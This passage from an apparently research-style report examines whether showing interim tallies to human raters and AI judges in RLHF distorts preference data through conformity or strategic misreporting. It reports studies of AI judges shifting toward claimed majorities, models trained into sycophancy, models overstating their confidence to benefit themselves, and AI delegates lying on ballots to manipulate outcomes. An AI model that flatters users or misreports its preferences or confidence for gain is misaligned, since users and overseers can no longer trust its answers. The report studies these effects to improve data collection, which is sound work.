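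Changing the aggregation rule is a stronger test, because researchers can keep the summary the same. In the Delphi trials, a participant who wanted to save an item had no reason to raise her score from 7 to 9, since both scores counted equally toward the 70%. If the researchers had kept the items with the highest averages, a 9 would have helped more. Participants who conform should give similar scores under both rules if they see the same summary, while strategic participants should give more 9s when scores are averaged, if they understand the rule.

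In experiments by Forsythe and colleagues and by Bassi, participants manipulated their votes significantly more often under plurality than under the Borda count, according to Tal and colleagues. Conformity alone wouldn't predict this difference. But people can also see more easily how to manipulate a plurality vote, so the result may reflect what participants understood as much as what they could gain.

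Strategic behavior should also grow with the stakes. When Fairstein and colleagues paid some participants more for a second-choice win, those participants voted for their second choice more often. Participants who lost money when their last choice won didn't seem to care much about the loss, but this result is less certain because the researchers varied the last-choice payment for only 25 people. To test this in RLHF, a developer could tell only some raters that their answers will train the model, as Treiman, Ho and Kool did in their fairness experiments.

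People who want to change the result have the most reason to lie when the race is close, while people who tend to conform should feel more pressure from a large, clear majority. Tal and colleagues varied how close their polls were and found little effect, although with 103 voters, participants abandoned a trailing favorite significantly more often when it was further behind. With 10,007 voters, this effect practically disappeared. Most people seemed to look at the order of the candidates and ignore the gaps between them. People who don't lie more in close contests could therefore still be lying strategically, because they may be trying to influence the result without working out their chances.

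Conformity also depends on factors that shouldn't matter to someone rating strategically. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants matched lines by length after several actors had all given the same wrong answer aloud. According to the summary in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), participants went along with the actors on about 32% of these trials, but on only 5.5% when one other person disagreed with the group. In a 1990 experiment, people conformed 58% of the time when the others belonged to their own social group and 8% when they didn't.

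A developer could help distinguish conformity from strategic misreporting by showing raters a tally from people whose answers won't count toward the model. Raters who conform to people like themselves may still move toward the tally. A rater who wants to change the result should ignore it, unless it helps her guess how the raters whose answers do count will respond. RLHF raters usually work alone and in private, so they would probably conform less than Asch's participants, who had to disagree aloud with a roomful of people.

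### The missing experiment with RLHF raters

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned RLHF raters to see or not see other raters' answers, although a small or recent one would be easy to miss. The closest are the delivery-game experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues and the driving experiment by Dandekar and colleagues. These randomly varied what participants saw but never showed them other people's choices.

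*Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021) includes a checklist for designers of crowdwork tasks, with a question about whether workers get any idea of how others have judged the same items. For example, workers may be more likely to call a product relevant to the search "paella pan" after seeing that most others did. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue more broadly that researchers should test directly whether the conditions under which raters work distort RLHF data.

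A summary could affect raters less in RLHF than it did in the studies of voters and panelists, who saw figures for the exact candidates, time slots or outcomes they were judging. RLHF raters mostly see new pairs of replies, so a tally from an earlier round could show them only a general tendency, such as a preference for longer replies. They would have to decide whether it applied to the next pair.

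## AI systems that rate, and AI systems that read the summary

Developers also use AI judges, language models that compare two outputs and pick the better one. They are easier to experiment on than people because a researcher can give a judge the same question with and without a sentence about the majority in its instructions. Information about what raters like can also reach the model being trained, which produces the outputs, and AI delegates, which answer on a person's behalf.

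### Judges that see a claimed majority

A bandwagon effect occurs when a judge changes its verdict toward a stated majority. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested 15 judges for this effect, using 439 questions from public preference datasets. Each question came with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The researchers asked which was better, then added a sentence claiming that 60, 70, 80 or 90% of people considered the rejected answer better. They also repeated every original question without the claim, because judges sometimes change their verdicts for no apparent reason.

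Seven of the judges were ordinary language models, which briefly explained their verdicts. The other eight were typed decision models, which are cheaper and return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The table covers all seven language models and three of the typed models.

| Judge | Verdicts per 100 that changed on a plain repeat | Verdicts per 100 that changed after the claim | Difference |
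|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 19 | 15 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Jev 1.13 (typed) | 2 | 22 | 20 |
| Perplexity Decider (typed) | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| Clef (typed) | 0 | 27 | 27 |

Without the plain repeat, Qwen3.8-27B would have seemed to follow the majority in 15 cases out of 100 instead of 6. Lukassen and colleagues count a difference as a bias only when its whole 95% interval lies above 5. None of the five language models from 2026 met that condition, but five of the eight typed models did. Perplexity Decider and Clef are both versions of Qwen3.8-27B, so turning it into a typed model apparently made it much easier to sway. The study didn't isolate the cause, which could be the extra training, the form of the request or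 the missing explanation.

The claim mostly changed low-confidence verdicts. Across most of the study's tests, the typed models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. A claimed majority of 90% also swayed every typed model more than a claimed majority of 60% did.

These figures show the effect of a false claim about the exact pair being compared. A true tally of 90% is strong evidence if a developer wants a judge to predict popular taste, but a judge that relies on the tally can't serve as an independent check on it.

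A developer can also give a judge a summary of an earlier round by pasting verdicts from that round into its instructions as examples. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), examples in which most answers were accepted raised a judge's acceptance rate to 20 to 30 points above the human consensus on two question-answering datasets. An equal skew toward rejection left the rate close to the consensus. The researchers didn't test a stronger skew toward rejection.

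### Does reasoning protect a judge?

Studies disagree about whether reasoning before answering helps an AI judge resist the majority. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reported that false majority claims sharply reduced the accuracy of even DeepSeek-R1, the strongest reasoning model it tested. Two models often began their reasoning with an independent assessment, then gradually adopted the majority's view. But *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that turning on a model's thinking mode made it more robust to every bias tested, including the bandwagon effect.

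The two studies may disagree partly because they used different kinds of questions. In the first, reasoning models did better than ordinary models on factual questions but about as well as them on human preferences. The second used only answers that researchers could verify.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, found a similar limit in 23 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. The models answered questions alone, then again after reading that several other models unanimously gave a different answer. Reasoning before answering made them better both at keeping right answers when the other models were wrong (by 7.2 points) and at adopting right answers when the others were correct (by 9.6 points), but only in subjects where they could reliably work out the answer. In other subjects, one improved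 at the expense of the other. A judge can't derive a rater's taste for short replies, so reasoning will probably help less there.

Instructions to resist the group also had a drawback. The most effective published one, which asks the model to reflect on its answer, helped models keep 7.9 points more of their correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. But it also made them 15.3 points less likely to accept a correction from peers who were right.

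### What looks like conformity between models

In Hussain and Nielbo's study, when a group unanimously gave a wrong answer, the models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on MMLU, 54.8% on a set of hard science questions and 71.0% on questions asking for a fact from memory. The researchers compared these answers with the models' first answers and did not test how often the models changed their answers when simply asked again, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. But in every dataset, the models switched to the group's answer in at least 84% of the cases where they abandoned a correct one, which random changes would not produce.

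A model may be reacting more to the repeated answer than to the group. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six small open-weight models multiple-choice questions, then inserted some text and asked again. When the text included an answer, it was the same wrong answer repeated six times.

| Text before the second answer | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
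| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| "The answer is X," with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from "Person 1," "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The same answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Attributing the repeated answer to people didn't increase its effect, although attributing it to experts did. If these results carried over to preference collection, a judge might shift toward an option just because its instructions repeatedly call that option better. Lukassen and colleagues showed that an irrelevant sentence has little effect on most judges, but they didn't test a bare statement that one answer is better, so their results can't separate the majority's influence from the assertion's. Hu and Qu's models had at most 9 billion parameters and came from older families, so current judges may also react less than those models did.

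Who the peers are can still matter. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, 12 open-weight models adopted a wrong answer from seven unlabeled peers 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 17.4% when the researchers labeled the peers as AI systems like the model itself. It was 11.8% for peers labeled as human, which was not significantly different from the unlabeled rate. Telling an AI judge what other AI judges chose might therefore sway it more than reporting the same tally from people. Asking the models to reason first halved the rate for unlabeled peers to 6.7%.

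Evidence is mixed on whether one dissenter reduces conformity. Hussain and Nielbo found that one dissenter who gave the correct answer reduced it by 7.5 points on MMLU. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, a correct answer from a member of the model's own group made no difference when the rest of that group was wrong, and a correct answer from an outsider raised conformity to 21.4%.

Using several judges doesn't solve the problem if all of them read the same message. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) found that a false message from peers raised the average error rate of six models on harmless content from 56.5% to 87.5%, and the error rate of their majority vote from 43% to 100%.

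A model's internal states might show whether it has dropped its first answer when it gives in or still holds it. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for traces of the original premise in four models, where the share of agents that gave in ranged from 8% to 90%. The traces were strongest in the model that gave in least and weakest in the one that gave in most, but the two in between didn't fit the pattern. The paper presents this as an observation, not a finding.

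### Models that vote with a goal

The judges in these tests had no stake in the result, so their changed verdicts weren't strategic misreports. Researchers who study strategic behavior usually give a model a goal or a set of preferences, which makes the experiment a kind of role-play. Such an experiment can show that a model can find a lie that serves its assigned aims, but not that it would look for one when acting as an ordinary judge.

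Some models can find such lies. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested language models in procedures like those that assign students to schools. The models mostly reported their preferences truthfully under two strategyproof procedures. Under the Boston mechanism, a school first admits students who ranked it first, so a student can gain by not giving her top rank to a school that will reject her. Models that knew everyone's preferences and the number of places sometimes misreported under this mechanism, and in the cases the researchers examined, misreporting was likely to get them a match at least as good as honesty would have. Under a more complicated procedure, their misreports often left them worse off. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating.

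*The Confidence Game* (2026) studied false reports of confidence rather than preferences. Researchers told a model its true chance of getting a task right, then let it choose what confidence to report to a user who would decide whether to hire it. The model sometimes overstated its confidence when doing so could benefit it.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) has the design closest to the case of a rater who sees a tally. It uses 600 small elections, each with five voters and three to five options. The model receives one voter's true ranking, the other four ballots and the voting rule, which may be Borda, plurality or one of three others. A program checks every ballot the model could cast to find whether any lie would help and which would help most. A lie would help in only half the elections, so researchers can distinguish a model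 that lies well from one that lies indiscriminately.

Each election comes with four sets of instructions. Two tell the model to get the best winner it can for its voter, one tells it to vote according to its true preferences, and one reminds it that honest voting matters. A lie under either of the last two would be better evidence of unprompted misreporting than a lie told on request. But none of the four gives the model a ranking and a tally with no comment on how to vote, which is the situation a careless developer would be most likely to create.

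Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have published the test without results for any language model. They calculate only how well simple strategies would do. A randomly chosen ballot would improve the result in 22% of the elections where a lie can help, and in 13% of those that use Borda. A model would have to beat these figures to show any skill.

In an earlier study, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. The networks learned to manipulate the Borda count comparatively easily. Training a network to manipulate is different from prompting a model to do it, and even more different from a model doing it spontaneously. No published experiment seems to show a language model that had been given no goal misreporting a preference after seeing a tally in order to change the final result.

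### When the model in training learns what raters like

Unlike a judge, a model in training has its outputs scored by raters and scores none itself. Yet it can also come to produce what its evaluators like instead of what is correct. Researchers call this sycophancy when the model defers to a user's views.

A user may reveal in the prompt which answer she would like to hear, for example by writing that she is fairly sure the answer is B. Hussain and Nielbo cite earlier studies in which models deferred to people even though the models' own answers were correct, and another study that reduced the problem with training data designed for the purpose.

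It may also be in the training data. The win rate alone can't show whether the models that Singh and colleagues trained on more Arena data won more often because they learned to answer prompts like Arena's better, to write in a style that Arena's voters like, or both.

Raters' preferences enter training through the reward. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable. The company said that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward that kept this behavior in check.

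A small calculation shows how a mild preference among raters can produce this. Suppose a user holds a mistaken view, and the model can either correct her or agree. If raters choose the agreeable answer over the correct one 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula puts its score ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 higher. When the developer trains the policy to maximize the score, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model, the best policy satisfies

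odds of agreeing after training = odds of agreeing before training × e^(0.405/β)

If the model agreed 10% of the time before training, it ends up agreeing about 86% of the time with a weak penalty (β = 0.1), but only 14% of the time with a penalty ten times stronger (β = 1).

The result resembles a strategic misreport because the model gives an answer it would not otherwise have given and scores higher for it. But the calculation contains only scores and frequencies. Training makes high-scoring answers more frequent whether or not the model represents the raters or plans to please them. A rater who exaggerates after seeing a tally, by contrast, does so to change the outcome.

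Strategic behavior and trained habit can be hard to tell apart from a model's answers alone. A model that changes its answers based on the prompt's description of the evaluator is using that information, but it may be following a pattern learned in training without pursuing any goal. A model that learned to agree because agreement was rewarded may also keep agreeing when nobody is scoring it, which would not be expected if its agreement were purely strategic.

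AI judges can also pass on a majority's opinion to the model being trained. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, a claimed majority raised the probability that Clef gave to the majority's answer by 0.26 on average. For the median typed model, the probability moved by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of the prompts without changing the verdict. A developer who uses this probability as a reward would therefore train the policy toward the claimed majority's answer even when the judge's verdict stayed the same.

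### Delegates that answer for a person

An AI delegate answers questions on behalf of a person, its principal. An early example, *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), trained six models on volunteers' choices between pairs of policy proposals to predict each person's other choices. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) notes that researchers usually judge such systems by how closely they match what people say they prefer. A delegate that only reports its principal's preferences has little use for an interim summary, because other people's votes don't change those preferences.

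A delegate instructed to get the best outcome for its principal would use the summary. If the developer averages scores, the delegate would exaggerate its scores away from the published average. If the developer uses a Borda count, the delegate could try every possible ranking and submit the one that helps its principal most. Five options have only 120 possible rankings, so a computer could check them all almost instantly, while few human raters would try.

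Many delegates misreporting at once could harm the people they represent. In the example with 23 raters, suppose each of the nine who like B best has a delegate that sees the scores. One delegate can get B elected by falsely putting A above C. But if all nine delegates run on the same model, they will probably make the same calculation and all misreport, and A, their raters' last choice, will win. A delegate that expected its copies to do whatever it did would report honestly and accept C, which wins when everyone reports honestly.

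Some AI delegates already receive interim information. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025) describes delegates that bid for a person in an auction. At each step, the delegate sees the current prices and who would get which items, then decides whether to ask the person another question or report that the person is satisfied. In preference collection for AI training, however, no published experiment seems to have compared a delegate's answers with and without a tally.

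The principal may also mislead her own delegate. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) analyzes this as a game in which group members choose how much of their preferences to reveal to the AI systems representing them. A developer might limit what a delegate can report to prevent exaggeration, but the limit can give the principal a new reason to lie. If a delegate reduces every score by a fifth, a person who wants it to report 4 has to tell it 5.

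*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) proves that no limit on a delegate can do all three things a developer would want: restrict what the delegate does, leave its principal no reason to lie to it, and preserve its capabilities. The researchers also imposed a cap on models from five providers and found that a principal could gain by overstating her preferences with each of them. A person who has seen a tally could therefore slant the result through a delegate that faithfully reports whatever she tells it.

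## Choosing what to disclose, and testing its effect

A developer can control what raters learn before collection ends, instead of limiting what they or their delegates may report. The developer can withhold the summary of interim results, collect answers before showing it, delay or blur the figures, show reasons instead, or fix the questions in advance. A developer who takes the median of scores on a single scale needs these measures less, because the median is strategyproof.

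### Withholding the summary

A rater who never sees a tally can't conform to it or use it to decide how to misreport. The preference dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) was collected in nearly this way. In two waves, April to May and September to October 2025, 3,603 paid annotators in five countries gave their preferences. Their instructions asked for their own opinions and told them to avoid being influenced by outside sources such as news articles and social media trends. The instruction depended on the annotators' cooperation, and they could read such sources during the more than four months between waves.

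When the developer averages scores, withholding the summary doesn't stop a rater from exaggerating, because she can guess the result. Raters may also infer it from the updated model or from each other. If the summary leaks to a few raters, only they can adjust their answers to it. Withholding the summary also lets raters keep repeating mistakes that it might have exposed, and prevents anyone outside the company from checking the count.

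### A blind first answer

A developer can instead store a rater's answer before showing her how others answered the same question. It may then let her answer again and keep both answers. If the developer trains only on first answers, the rater can't use a question's tally to decide how to answer it. The second answers show what she would say after seeing the tally, which is useful for factual questions such as the dose of a medicine. But asking twice takes more of her time, and a developer who discards the second answers loses genuine corrections.

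A rater gives her first answer before seeing the tally for that question, but she may already have seen the tallies for earlier ones. If she has just learned that 70% preferred the longer reply in one pair, she can use that to guess the majority's choice in the next. To prevent this, the developer has to collect a whole batch of first answers before showing any results. Even then, a rater who knows that others will see the tally may slant her first answers to influence it.

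Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a related rule. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings" and may become "Helpful" or "Not Helpful." X displays a note publicly if enough people with different points of view rate it helpful.

Each rater has a score for how well her ratings match the final statuses of notes. If late ratings counted toward this score, she could raise it by going back to old notes and copying their statuses. An older edition of Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* therefore counts only "valid" ratings. For notes written since May 18, 2022, a valid rating meets three conditions:

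- the rater gave it within 48 hours of the note's creation, because Community Notes publishes all rating data after that;
- she gave it before the note received its first status other than "Needs More Ratings," or before its latest switch between "Helpful" and "Not Helpful";
- the note ended up with one of those two statuses.

Her score is

(s − 10h) / t

where t is the number of valid ratings she has made, s is how many of them matched the final status, and h is the number of notes she rated helpful that other raters overwhelmingly marked as harassment or abuse. Community Notes scores notes in two rounds, and her ratings enter the second only if her score is at least 0.66. With 15 matches in 20 valid ratings, she scores 0.75 and her ratings count. If one of the notes she called helpful was abusive, she drops to 0.25 and they don't.

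The rule makes copying harder, but it doesn't stop a rater from using a published status to decide how to vote. Community Notes counts valid and invalid ratings equally when it determines a note's status. Suppose a note has just become "Helpful" and a rater wants to change that. She can rate it unhelpful at almost no risk to her score. If the status stays the same, her rating came too late to be valid, so it can't count as a miss. If the status switches to "Not Helpful" and she rated within the 48 hours, her rating becomes valid and counts as a match. She loses only if the status later switches back. Community Notes could ignore late ratings, but then a note could keep its status after new facts had shown the note to be wrong.

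Raters still have a reason to predict the majority instead of saying what they think. A sincere rater who disagrees with the final status on 8 of 20 notes scores 0.60, so her ratings don't enter the second round. A separate measure, Rating Impact, works similarly. Social Media Today quotes Twitter (now X) as saying that new contributors need a Rating Impact of at least 5 before they can write notes.

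A request for a rating may reveal something about earlier ratings. Community Notes' *Needs Your Help ranking* describes a tab and alerts that point contributors to notes that need ratings. The criteria favor notes that early raters liked and that may be close to becoming "Helpful." A contributor who knows this can guess from an alert that the note is doing well and that her rating could decide its status. A developer who asks raters about near-ties leaks the same kind of information.

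### Delay, rounding and reasons

A developer who publishes results only after collection ends lets outsiders check them without influencing the answers. If it instead publishes each round's results one round late, raters can still react to the old figures, which can make their answers worse. In the earlier example, a rater thinks a reply deserves a 4, and nine others score it too. If the last average she saw from them was 6, she will report 1 to pull the overall average down. But if their average has since fallen to 3, her report brings the overall average to 2.8, which is further from her own view than the 3.1 an honest 4 would have produced.

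Rounding the results hides small differences. Suppose 100 raters choose between a long reply and a shorter one, and the developer announces only whether support for the long reply is below 60%, from 60% to 80%, or above 80%. One rater's answer will usually leave the announcement unchanged. But if 59 of the other 99 choose the long reply, her answer decides which range the developer announces. Rounding makes a lie less likely to change the announcement, but it doesn't limit the effect when one does, and raters can still tell when one reply is well ahead.

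If raters see reasons instead of figures, one might read that the third step in the long reply is wrong without learning how many people agree. She can check the claim and correct her answer, but she has no majority to follow, which may be why Meijering and Tobi's Delphi panelists agreed less when they saw only reasons. Reading reasons takes time, and someone has to choose which ones to show. If seven of ten comments favor the long reply, raters can treat them as a vote count. Showing equal numbers from each side hides the split but may make a fringe objection look common. Raters who want to influence the model can also write misleading reasons.

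### Fixing the questions in advance

If a developer fixes each rater's questions before collection starts, raters cannot infer interim results from the questions they are asked, and early raters cannot steer later questions. A looser version, the nondivulging policy described earlier, lets a rater's next question depend on her own answers but not on anyone else's.

In RLHF, the main drawback of writing questions at the start is that they can't include replies from later versions of the model. Bai and colleagues' test suggests that such replies make the training data more useful. A developer could compromise by drawing random pairs from the latest model and fixing their order within each batch. Raters would then learn nothing from the choice of pairs, but they might still notice how the model had changed. Restricting questions to options that can still win protects the direction of raters'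 answers in the Borda model, but the developer has to use interim results to choose those questions.

### What differential privacy can guarantee

Adding the right kind of noise to a summary limits how much any rater can gain by manipulating it. Differential privacy is the standard way to measure this. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) defines a method as ε-differentially private if changing one person's report can raise the expected value of the output by a factor of at most e^ε, for any way of assigning non-negative values to outputs.

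Suppose a summary is ε-private in each rater's answers, and the outcomes she cares about are worth between 0 and U to her. If her own later answers stay the same, her lie can affect those outcomes through the summary only by changing how other people respond to it. Her expected utility after lying is then at most e^ε times her expected utility after an honest answer, so

gain from the lie through the summary ≤ (e^ε − 1) × U

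With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 0.105U. The values of ε add up over rounds, so after five such summaries the total is 0.5 and the limit is about 0.65U.

A tighter limit on a rater's gain from misreporting is U × tanh(ε/2). If she expects little from honesty, she can only multiply a small amount, and if she already expects nearly U, she has almost nothing left to gain. The limit follows from applying the definition both to her utility and to the amount by which it falls short of U. It is about 0.05U for ε = 0.1 and about 0.245U for five rounds at that ε. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026), a paper on private images, gives the same expression as a limit on how much the probability of any output can change.

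These figures hold only if the noise protects everything a rater has contributed. *Minimax optimal differentially private synthetic data for smooth queries* (2026) extends the limit to h changed entries, where it becomes tanh(εh/2). If a developer calculates the noise for a single answer with ε = 0.1 and a rater gives 50 answers, the limit is 0.987U, so the noise barely limits her gain. Pai and Roth show that ε similarly becomes kε when k people coordinate their reports, so ten friends facing one summary with ε = 0.1 have a limit of 0.46U.

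Privacy also makes a summary less accurate, especially in a small group. One method that Pai and Roth describe, the exponential mechanism, picks what to publish at random but favors options with high scores:

probability of publishing option r ∝ e^(ε × score(r) / (2Δ))

Here Δ is the most that one person can change any score. In the example with 23 raters, C has 25 Borda points, B has 24 and A has 20, and one rater can change a score by up to 2. With ε = 0.1, the mechanism names C as the leader 35% of the time, B 34% and A 31%, so raters learn almost nothing from the result. With 2,300 raters in the same proportions, it names C 92% of the time. Privacy therefore removes little information when the pool is so large that one rater has little influence anyway, but much more when a few raters supply most of the answers.

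The guarantee doesn't cover a rater's direct effect on the final result. If the developer averages ten scores, the rater can still lower the average by reporting 1 instead of 4, however noisy the summaries were. The guarantee also doesn't stop her from using the summary to plan her later answers, since she can usually still tell which way to exaggerate despite the noise.

A developer could also limit the direct effect by making the final result differentially private. According to *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011), McSherry and Talwar were the first to use differential privacy to limit what people can gain by lying to a mechanism. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz objected that the same limit applies to what people can gain by being honest. If one rater's answers barely affect the model, she has no more reason to answer truthfully than at random, and lying is sometimes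 her best strategy.

Pai and Roth suggest that the problem shrinks when a person's report also has consequences for her alone. In their example, a seller sets a price privately and then holds each buyer to her stated value. A buyer who overstates that value may have to pay more than the product is worth to her. A developer could perhaps do something similar by giving each rater a version of the model that follows her own stated preferences.

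### The case for showing raters something

People who can't see what others have done may make poor choices even if they aren't trying to mislead anyone. Blum, Morgenstern and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy-Preserving Public Information for Sequential Games*, study a game in which people arrive one at a time and choose among resources that lose value as more people use them. Suppose 100 people can each choose a shared resource or a private one. The shared resource is worth 1 to the first person, 1/2 to the second, 1/3 to the third and so on, while each private resource is worth slightly less than 1. If nobody knows what the others have chosen, everyone may pick the shared resource and get a total of about 5, when they could have had almost 100 by spreading out.

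With an exact public count, people who take the best available resource always get at least a quarter of the best possible total. With a differentially private count, the guarantee is weaker, but the shortfall grows only with powers of the logarithm of the number of people. Blum and colleagues also found instances of related games in which noisy information led to better results than exact information.

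Their players want to avoid crowds, but raters comparing two replies have no such reason to spread out. The result applies better when volunteers choose what to work on, such as which of 200 draft rules to review. A public count of reviews per draft would help them cover neglected drafts without revealing whether the reviews were favorable.

Disclosure also lets outsiders check the process. X publishes both the Community Notes algorithm and the data behind it so that anyone can audit them. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reran the algorithm on the ratings from 2021 to 2025 and found that a small minority of users supplied a disproportionate share of the ratings and were much more politically polarized than contributors overall. X's users could hardly have discovered this from the published notes alone. Such an audit doesn't require a live tally, so an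 AI developer could make one possible by publishing its data after collection ends.

### When hiding the current rule backfires

Secrecy can also increase a developer's errors if people act on outdated information. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker who accepts or rejects a series of people, such as college applicants. Applicants can change some of their features to improve their chances, for example by retaking a test. After each decision, the decision-maker learns whether the applicant was qualified and may update the acceptance rule, called a classifier. Rejecting a qualified applicant or accepting an unqualified one counts as a mistake.

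In the usual version of this problem, applicants see the current classifier before they act. In Shao and colleagues' version, applicants see only past classifiers and average them, giving less weight to older ones. Each step back in time multiplies the weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1.

A simplified version of one of their proofs shows the harm in not announcing a rule change. Suppose a qualified student can take either of two tests, and a college has long accepted students who took the first. The college then learns that it should require the second and switches without announcing it. With γ = 0.9, the new rule outweighs the old one in students' minds only after it has applied for seven rounds. Until then, qualified students keep taking the first test, and the college keeps rejecting them. If the college had announced the change, they would have taken the second test at once.

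In the worst case, hiding the classifier multiplies the number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9, unless the decision-maker has only a few possible rules to choose from. Secrecy can also keep the decision-maker from learning applicants' true features. An applicant who sees that she can't succeed has no reason to change her features, so the decision-maker can observe the true ones. If she has to guess the rule, she may change them pointlessly, and the decision-maker can't tell what they were originally. In some cases, this multiplies the number of mistakes by the largest number of different sets of original features that could lead to the same final features.

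The setting differs from preference collection in several ways. Applicants want a favorable decision about themselves, while raters influence a model that many people will use. Applicants change their features, while raters report preferences. The decision-maker eventually learns each applicant's true label, but no later event reveals which of two replies a rater truly preferred. Shao and colleagues also assume that past classifiers stay visible, so their results don't cover a decision-maker who has never revealed anything. Those results are worst-case limits for learning methods that make no random choices, so they don't predict a typical system's error rate.

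The finding that carries over best is that people who can't see the current state may respond to an old one. This applies most directly when a developer publishes several tallies and then stops. Raters may keep correcting for a majority that no longer exists, as in the example where the average fell from 6 to 3. A developer who plans to keep tallies secret would do better to do so from the first round.

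### A randomized test

A developer can test a disclosure policy by randomly assigning raters to three groups and running three rounds. Nobody sees a tally during the first round. One group sees a true tally of the first round before the second round, another sees the same tally before the third, and the last never sees it. The developer should randomize by rater rather than by question, because a rater can't forget a tally she has seen.

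All three groups should compare replies from the same model, and the developer shouldn't update that model until the test is over. Otherwise, one group's answers would change the replies that the other groups see. Raters who talk to each other should be in the same group. If raters know in advance that they will see a tally, they may slant even their first answers, so the developer should tell them at the start only that the information they see may vary. To measure this slanting, the developer could announce the tally in advance to a random half of the raters who will see one.

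For every answer, the developer needs to record:

- who gave it, when, and in which batch;
- which version of the model produced the replies;
- which summary was on the screen, and whether the rater opened it;
- what agreement scores or other feedback she had received by then.

Suppose that, without a summary, raters choose the longer reply 50% of the time in the second round, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 55%. The standard formula for the number of independent judgments per group is

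(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

or about 1,600 with a small margin. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. A starting share of 50% is the most demanding case. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% takes only about 1,250 judgments.

Judgments from the same rater aren't independent, because some people like long replies more than others do. If each rater gives m judgments and the correlation between two judgments by the same rater is ρ, the developer must multiply the sample by

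1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 50 judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 3.45. Each group then needs about 5,500 judgments from 111 raters, so three groups need 333 raters. Testing all three pairs of groups takes about a third more raters, because each test needs a stricter threshold to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

Asking the same raters more questions soon stops helping. At this correlation, even unlimited answers from one rater give only as much information as 20 independent judgments, so each group needs at least 80 raters. Many real projects couldn't meet this requirement. Anthropic's early collection, for example, relied at one stage mostly on about 20 crowdworkers. With ten raters in each group, a developer could reliably detect only shifts of about 14 points or more. It could detect smaller shifts by subtracting each rater's first-round average from their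 later average, which removes stable differences in taste.

The simplest sound analysis computes one average per rater and compares those averages between groups. The developer should analyze raters in their assigned groups even if they never opened the summary, because those who open it may differ from those who don't. It should also compare how many raters leave each group, since those with minority views may quit after seeing the summary.

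### Reading the results

In the table, the "early" group sees the tally before the second round, and the "late" group before the third. The readings follow from the design, not from any experiment.

| What happens | Most likely reading | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All groups stay close together | The tally has no large average effect | Smaller shifts, or shifts in opposite directions that cancel out |
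| The early group moves toward the majority in round 2, and the late group follows in round 3 | The tally pulls answers toward the majority | Whether raters learned, conformed, sought approval or compromised strategically |
| The early group moves away from the majority, and the late group follows | Some raters are pushing back against the result | Whether they are exaggerating or have found a flaw in the majority's choice |
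| All groups move by the same amount | Practice, fatigue or different questions changed the answers | Whether a leak reached everyone |
| The late group moves in round 2 along with the early one, but the third group doesn't | The tally leaked to the late group | How many of its raters saw it |
| The early group moves in round 2 but returns by round 3 | The effect fades | Whether a new tally each round would renew it |

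The average can stay the same when raters react to the tally in opposite ways, so the developer should also compare raters by their first answers. For example, the tally may lead raters who first preferred short replies to choose them more often, while undecided raters move toward long ones, leaving the overall share unchanged. Each group should be compared with raters who gave similar first answers but saw no tally, because extreme first answers drift back toward the average even without one.

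To find out why answers changed, a developer can repeat the test and tell some raters that their answers won't be used for training, which should remove only the strategic shifts. For factual questions, the developer can also check whether the answers became more accurate. If seeing the tally raises accuracy when the majority is right and lowers it equally when the majority is wrong, raters are probably copying the majority instead of checking the replies.

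If disclosing interim results shifts the ratings, whether to stop disclosing them depends on what the ratings are for. A developer looking for factual errors may welcome a 5-point shift toward correct answers, but one measuring how a community is divided should treat a shift of that size as an error.

### Data with no record of disclosure

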